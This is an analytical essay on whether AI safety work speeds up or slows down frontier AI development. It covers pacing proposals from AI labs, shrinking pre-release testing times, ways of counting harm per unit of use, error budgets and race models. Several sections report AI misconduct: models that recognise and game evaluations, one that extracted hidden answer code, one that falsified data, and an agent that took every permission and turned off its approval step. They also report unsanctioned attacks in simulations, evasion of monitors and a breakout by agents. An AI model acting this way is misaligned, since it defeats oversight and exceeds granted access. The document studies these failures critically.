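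Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories said that competition made it impossible for any company to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

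In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the company announced on the day of Pachocki's warning that it had built an "automated research intern". The Trump administration rejected slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not.

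### Amodei's case for slowing down

Later that month, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his view. AI had started to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar goals could take over much of the internet. He treated the break-in as a warning to the whole industry because Anthropic and others had had similar but milder incidents.

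Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not plan, deceive or act independently to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models can, and he thinks one or two more years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His position is consistent with Anthropic's early argument that safety research needs powerful models. But the race that produced those models also strengthened competitors, and their presence now makes it difficult to slow down.

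He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Its evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and would check whether the company kept its promises, as government supervisors do inside some banks. The second step needs government help, partly because some agreements between competitors to limit their progress could be illegal.

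Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In an October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the speed of research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

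Outside evaluators can learn a lot about an AI company but may be unable to publish much of what they find. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after getting extensive access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports concern about evaluators' close ties to the industry and shared funders.

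### A threshold and a six-week delay

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold by itself.

At a comparable threshold, the 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to provide security designed to stop theft by governments, or to pause if it could not. The 2026 policy instead requires Anthropic to pursue goals such as better monitoring of its own development work and to publish its progress. It recommends the stronger security to the industry.

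On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced further voluntary steps by Anthropic to slow down and proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January to improve alignment and protect the weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security.

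Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was a real disadvantage. It happened because safety work was not ready, and a safety framework is meant to make a company wait in that case. But managers chose to wait, and they can choose differently next time. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its own Gemini models.

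Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days. Suppose a company produces such a model every 90 days and can do no useful research during the wait:

| Waiting period | Time between models | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 104 days | 16% |
| 60 days | 150 days | 67% |
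| 90 days | 180 days | 100% |

The effect would be smaller in practice because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Anthropic's trial tests the procedure more than it limits the pace.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise could reflect investors seeing caution as good for business, as people who argue that safety builds trust would expect. It could also reflect rumours, which had circulated all weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading is not enough to separate the two effects.

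### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate its safeguards before crossing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If companies kept to such limits, safety work would determine how soon they could advance.

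Any such agreement needs a measure of capability. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

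perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives the correct next pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. It is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work with OpenAI on common measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he argued that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. Such a limit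 would also be easy to game and push companies to put more effort into the stage it does not measure.

The FAA's rules for twin-engine aircraft relied on engine shutdown rates, which measured danger directly. Perplexity measures how powerful a model is, not how likely it is to cause harm. Pachocki would pair each limit with a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, but those milestones will be much harder to define than the limits.

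### Critics and the companies' answers

Several people who worked on these systems left because they did not believe the promises. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety the same year. He told Mills that he doesn't believe AI can be scaled safely and that companies should stop using their computing power to improve models.

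Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who had defended scaling policies in 2023 and now led Anthropic's alignment science, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further and urged the employees who care most about safety to leave the frontier companies.

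Amodei answers that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, and that it never meant rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says other companies become more interested in a safety practice when new recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. But he concedes that a company in the lead has more of this influence, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

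Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top. That overstates what Amodei wrote, but Mowshowitz makes good use of another of Amodei's concessions, that a company can influence its rivals from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of the benefit. Amodei replies that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead several times. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

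Matthew Petti made the opposite, libertarian objection in Reason in September, arguing that fear of superintelligence is itself making AI less safe. In his view, restrictions would give an unaccountable monopoly control of the technology and deprive the public of knowledge about AI and tools to defend against it. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report partly supports his complaint about secrecy. But a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it, and Kevin Esvelt's experiment showed that others can cheaply retrain such a model to help with biological weapons.

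The companies say they want to avoid a monopoly too. OpenAI says in its proposal that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Amodei wants evaluators inside every frontier company. He also wants a federal law that leaves states free to set stricter rules and does not shield companies from lawsuits. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

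Their lobbying has not always matched these statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts in several states, including Massachusetts, to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

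## Evidence that would separate the two cases for frontier AI

AI companies already hold most of the records that would show whether safety measures let frontier AI move faster. The simple model's questions give three tests: whether launches wait for safety work, whether harm per unit of use falls, and whether use grows by more than the safety gain allows. A fourth test is whether a company keeps its safety rule when doing so means losing money or a lead. In this section, "pace" means how soon companies release models and how much work they give them, except where the text specifies the speed of development.

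| Test | Data needed | Who has the data | Result that supports the brakes claim | Result that suggests legitimising use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limit | The date when each condition for a launch was ready | The company | Safety work usually finishes last, and launches wait for it | Computing power, product work or a rival's release sets the date, and testers get the time left over |
| Hazard rate | Harm by severity, and the amount of use | Companies, customers, police, hospitals and insurers | Outsiders find less harm per task | Only the company's own scores improve |
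| Overspending | Tasks, permissions and unsupervised hours before and after a safeguard | The company and its large customers | Use grows by less than the hazard rate falls | Use grows by more |
| Conflict | Each time the rule required a delay, what it cost and what managers did | The company, its board and any evaluators inside it | Managers wait | Managers change the rule or make an exception |

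### Do launches wait for safety work?

A launch date depends on whichever requirement is met last. Suppose a company has its product ready on day 40, enough computing power to serve customers on day 50, and its safety work done on day 60. Finishing the safety work 20 days sooner would bring the launch forward by only 10 days, because the company would still have to wait for computing power. If the safety work had been ready on day 45, finishing it sooner would not have moved the launch.

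No frontier company publishes such a timetable. The best public substitute is the time outside testers get with a model before its release. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts testing at six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models.

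Most of the later figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time |
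|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | about 6 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
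| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days |

The steepest fall came before the Financial Times reported it, and there has been no steady trend since. The rows are not strictly comparable, because these groups test for different dangers. But every testing period after GPT-4's is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most systemic risks.

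Short tests alone don't separate the two cases, because both sides would expect testing times to fall. A company whose launches waited for safety work would have a strong reason to automate that work. Better evidence is whether a company delays a launch when testers have not finished. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic released the model 12 days after Apollo received the first version. Apollo's formal assessment was therefore not a condition of that launch, though Anthropic's own safety work may have been.

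GPT-6.2 Astra is a more encouraging case. SecureBio, which tests for biological misuse, received the model on 26 October 2026. In a test about evading screening, an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every such request, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. The version with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the correction added a second layer of protection. Outside testing improved the model before launch, but the dates don't show whether the rest of the release was ready sooner.

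In June 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. According to Forkast, the government cleared the model on 26 June and OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to run their tests, and often shared a single connection with capped use. Companies give this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", which makes it hard for them to insist on a delay.

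Meanwhile, releases have become more frequent. *The Release Clock* counts flagship models from seven companies and finds that the average gap between consecutive releases by any of them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The same counts imply that each company released a new model about every 106 days on average in 2025 and every 55 days in early 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, based on the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

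Twenty business days take up about half of a 55-day interval. Companies can test while they do other work, and small updates may need less testing. But releases sped up while outside testers were complaining of too little time, which is hard to explain if outside testing was what limited the pace of releases.

### What limits development?

The development of stronger models appears to depend on other things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic progressed about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once the calculation includes the extra computing power that a company would buy to keep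 its faster researchers busy. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Under the formula, doubling labour raises the rate of progress by 46%, and doubling computing power raises it by 37%. The formula does not include safety, but safety could still matter indirectly, since a company that can monitor its AI agents reliably can let more of them do research unsupervised, which adds to labour.

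Safety concerns can also stop development. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before staff can use them widely as coding agents. It also paused work on these models where the required safeguards were missing. If OpenAI published how long those pauses lasted, outsiders could estimate how much time better safeguards would have saved.

### Counting harm per unit of use

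The most widely quoted figures on AI harm are counts of incidents that don't account for how much AI is used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, from a public database of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. In *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) cites the increase as evidence that safeguards are falling behind.

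Incidents rose by 55%. What that means for the hazard rate depends on how much more people used AI:

| Growth in use from 2024 to 2025 (assumed) | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|
| 20% | 29% higher |
| 55% | none |
| 100% | 22% lower |
| 300% | 61% lower |

Nobody knows which row is right. ComplexDiscovery quotes the Index's estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI. These figures count users, so someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who runs agents all day. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the rise in reports partly to AI's wider presence.

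The number of incidents is uncertain too. The database favours English-language media and prominent events, and its human editors, who review each case, keep adding cases from earlier years. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news in several languages. It averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, almost as many as the database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts give equal weight to a cloned shopping website and a chatbot praising Hitler.

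A useful record would show the number of failures of a given severity per task, using the same definitions every year. Outsiders would need access to companies' logs to compile it, and disclosure has recently worsened. According to Stanford HAI, the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Tests do measure failure rates, but different tests give different estimates of how much safer a new model is. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In it, k is Sol's failure rate divided by Astra's.

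| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% | about 200 |
| Unintended outcomes in office tasks | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Severe misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 |
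| Unauthorised attacks in simulated hacking tests | UK AI Security Institute | lower | higher | below 1 |

The last row comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt. Astra broke the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, and most of these results support that. But a company using a single result to justify a faster rollout could get almost any value of k, depending on which result it picked.

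### When a model knows it is being tested

A test measures the hazard rate only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 45% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.1% (0.55 × 2%). If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 80% of tests, they will measure 0.4%, and the new model will look nearly three times safer.

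Models' awareness of being evaluated could already be affecting test results. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much of this awareness and there was so little time for testing.

Forkast reported that Apollo's figure for how often models mentioned being tested fell from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model could have noticed fewer tests, or noticed them without writing it down. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore studied models' tendency to distinguish tests from real use separately from their ability to do so.

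OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A judge shown the original and a replay picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra also had about 57% fewer severe flags than its predecessor in cases where neither model mentioned a test. This makes test recognition a less likely explanation for the improvement, but doesn't rule out recognition that went unmentioned.

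Models also cheat on tests, which can make their abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. On its standard setup, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication, so even this outside measurement was not fully independent.

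### How much more work does a safer model get?

The replayed tasks allow a rough calculation of overspending, assuming that a company gives its agents a million tasks a month, that severe failures are as common in real use as in OpenAI's simulation, and that each one costs $1,000. The failure rates come from OpenAI, but the number of tasks and the cost per failure are invented.

| | Tasks a month (millions) | Severe failures | Cost per failure | Monthly cost | Safety gain spent |
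|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 1,346 | $1,000 | $1.35 million | – |
| New model, same use | 1 | 627 | $1,000 | $0.63 million | none |
| New model, twice the tasks | 2 | 1,254 | $1,000 | $1.25 million | 87% |
| New model, three times the tasks | 3 | 1,881 | $1,000 | $1.88 million | 174% |
| New model, twice the tasks and wider access | 2 | 1,254 | $2,000 | $2.51 million | 262% |

The company can double its use and still suffer slightly less total damage than with the old model, but only if it does not also give the agents access to more valuable systems. In the last row, total damage is almost twice what it was with the old model, even though each task is less likely to go wrong. Counting tasks would miss the most important change, which is the agents' access to more valuable systems.

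Companies expand what agents may do soon after a safer model arrives. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added "dots", always-on agents that use the model. To find out whether this expansion added more risk than the safer model removed, outsiders would need to know how many hours these agents run, which accounts they can reach and how often a person checks their work. The system card is not a substitute for this information, since OpenAI warned that the replayed tasks are mainly a guide to risk inside the company.

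Access can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In one failure OpenAI described, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour to fix failed code checks. The model gave the helper every available permission on its connected accounts and turned off the approval step.

### A rule that permits releases and stops them

Software companies have a working example of a safety rule that can speed up releases and also halt them. Google's engineers popularised the error budget to settle disputes between staff who wanted to launch new features and staff who had to keep services running. They first agree how reliable a service must be. If the target is 99.9% availability, the service may fail for 0.1% of the time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is

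0.001 × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes.

While some of the budget remains, developers can release changes without arguing about whether each is safe enough. Once failures have used it up, they release only urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. A team that makes its releases safer uses less of the budget on each one, so it can release more often. For that team, the brakes claim is true by design, and the limit on total failures stops it from exceeding the budget.

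A company could give AI agents a similar budget of, say, 500 severe failures a month. At the rate in OpenAI's simulation, a million tasks a month would use up that budget on the 24th day. Managers could then stop expanding the service, raise the limit, or reclassify some failures as minor, and their choice would be informative. Someone outside the product team would need to control the definitions of failure, because even honest changes to them affect the count. OpenAI, for example, recently increased the number of kinds of misbehaviour it tracks from 6 to 11.

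An error budget works when failures are frequent, quick to detect and minor enough to tolerate. Managers also have to follow it when a launch is worth a great deal. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the frontier developers will have to earn a return on that spending.

The public record of conflicts is short and mixed. Anthropic has delayed a training run at some cost, but it has also loosened requirements that were about to apply. The date when a company declares that it has crossed a threshold is also evidence. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models posed a low catastrophic risk as of 15 July but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

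In early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra, a METR employee who had not seen the confidential evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it, and the company said so itself within days. The delay could simply mean that the threshold was hard to measure. It would be more suspicious if a company regularly took longer to recognise thresholds that were more burdensome to it.

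### What race models predict

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to show why a company might not keep its rule. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

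A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

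s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.6.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 20% | 47% | 49% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 29% | 28% |

In these examples, the danger increases with the number of rivals, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other's progress. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. If companies published measures of their progress, as some propose, they could therefore increase the danger, although agreements to slow down need such measures. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent rivals from building trust.

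The model leaves out repeated races, multiple prizes, government intervention, and learning from smaller accidents. Most importantly, it assumes that precautions always slow a team down, so it treats the brakes claim as false and cannot test it. If safety work helps a company win customers or get permission to launch, the company has a stronger incentive to do it than the model implies.

In later models, including those by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, developers choose how much to spend on performance as well as safety. If safety becomes cheaper, a developer may spend the savings on a more powerful system. If more powerful systems are also more dangerous, total risk can rise, depending on how much danger increases with power. Nobody has measured that relationship for frontier AI.

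A small change to the 2013 model shows how this can happen. If an invention divides the danger of any given shortcut by k, the chance of disaster becomes (1 − s)/k. The example again has two hostile teams that don't know their capabilities (n = 2, e = 1, μ = 1.6).

| Reduction in danger (k) | Precautions each team chooses (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no invention) | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1.25 | 0.55 | 36% |
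| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% |

A modest improvement makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners becomes safer for each team and each fears that its rival will do it. Only an invention that makes shortcuts more than five times safer reduces the risk below its original level. These numbers depend on simple, invented assumptions, including that a team can drop any precaution. If a law fixed the level of precaution, s, at 0.8, every improvement would reduce the danger, and making shortcuts twice as safe (k = 2) would lower the chance of disaster to 10%.

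### Harm too rare to count

Nobody can measure the hazard rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, so we can't calculate how much of a safety gain a company has traded for speed. An error budget doesn't work either, because the first catastrophe would use up the whole budget. We can still test whether a safety limit is binding and how a company behaves when safety and speed conflict, because these tests concern management decisions that companies make every few months.

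A count of the smaller failures that would have to precede an accident could replace an accident record. Regulators used engine shutdowns this way when they let twin-engine aircraft cross oceans. For AI, the equivalents might be agents that escape a test environment, obtain passwords without permission or hide what they did. Companies would have to count these during training and internal testing as well as after release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a clever misaligned model would already cause harm before release, according to Axios. Aircraft regulators knew how the loss of one engine could lead to the loss of both, but no one has an equally good account of how many escaped agents to expect for each catastrophe.

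Testers can also attack the safeguards and measure how often they fail. But several safeguards can fail for the same reason, as two aircraft engines can when they share a maintenance fault. Multiplying their separate failure rates then understates the chance that they all fail at once. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers told it to, and that the model revealed less about misbehaviour in its written reasoning than its predecessor did. Monitors that read the same reasoning could therefore fail together.

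Such tests are becoming expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios that a realistic hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

Where neither precursors nor attacks give a reliable rate, a company can write down its full argument that a model is safe and have independent experts look for flaws in it. The company would state in advance which findings would stop the launch. This resembles aircraft certification, but the FAA can withhold a certificate, while most of today's AI testers can only publish their doubts. The experts would need the power to block a launch, access to the evidence, and enough time to use both.
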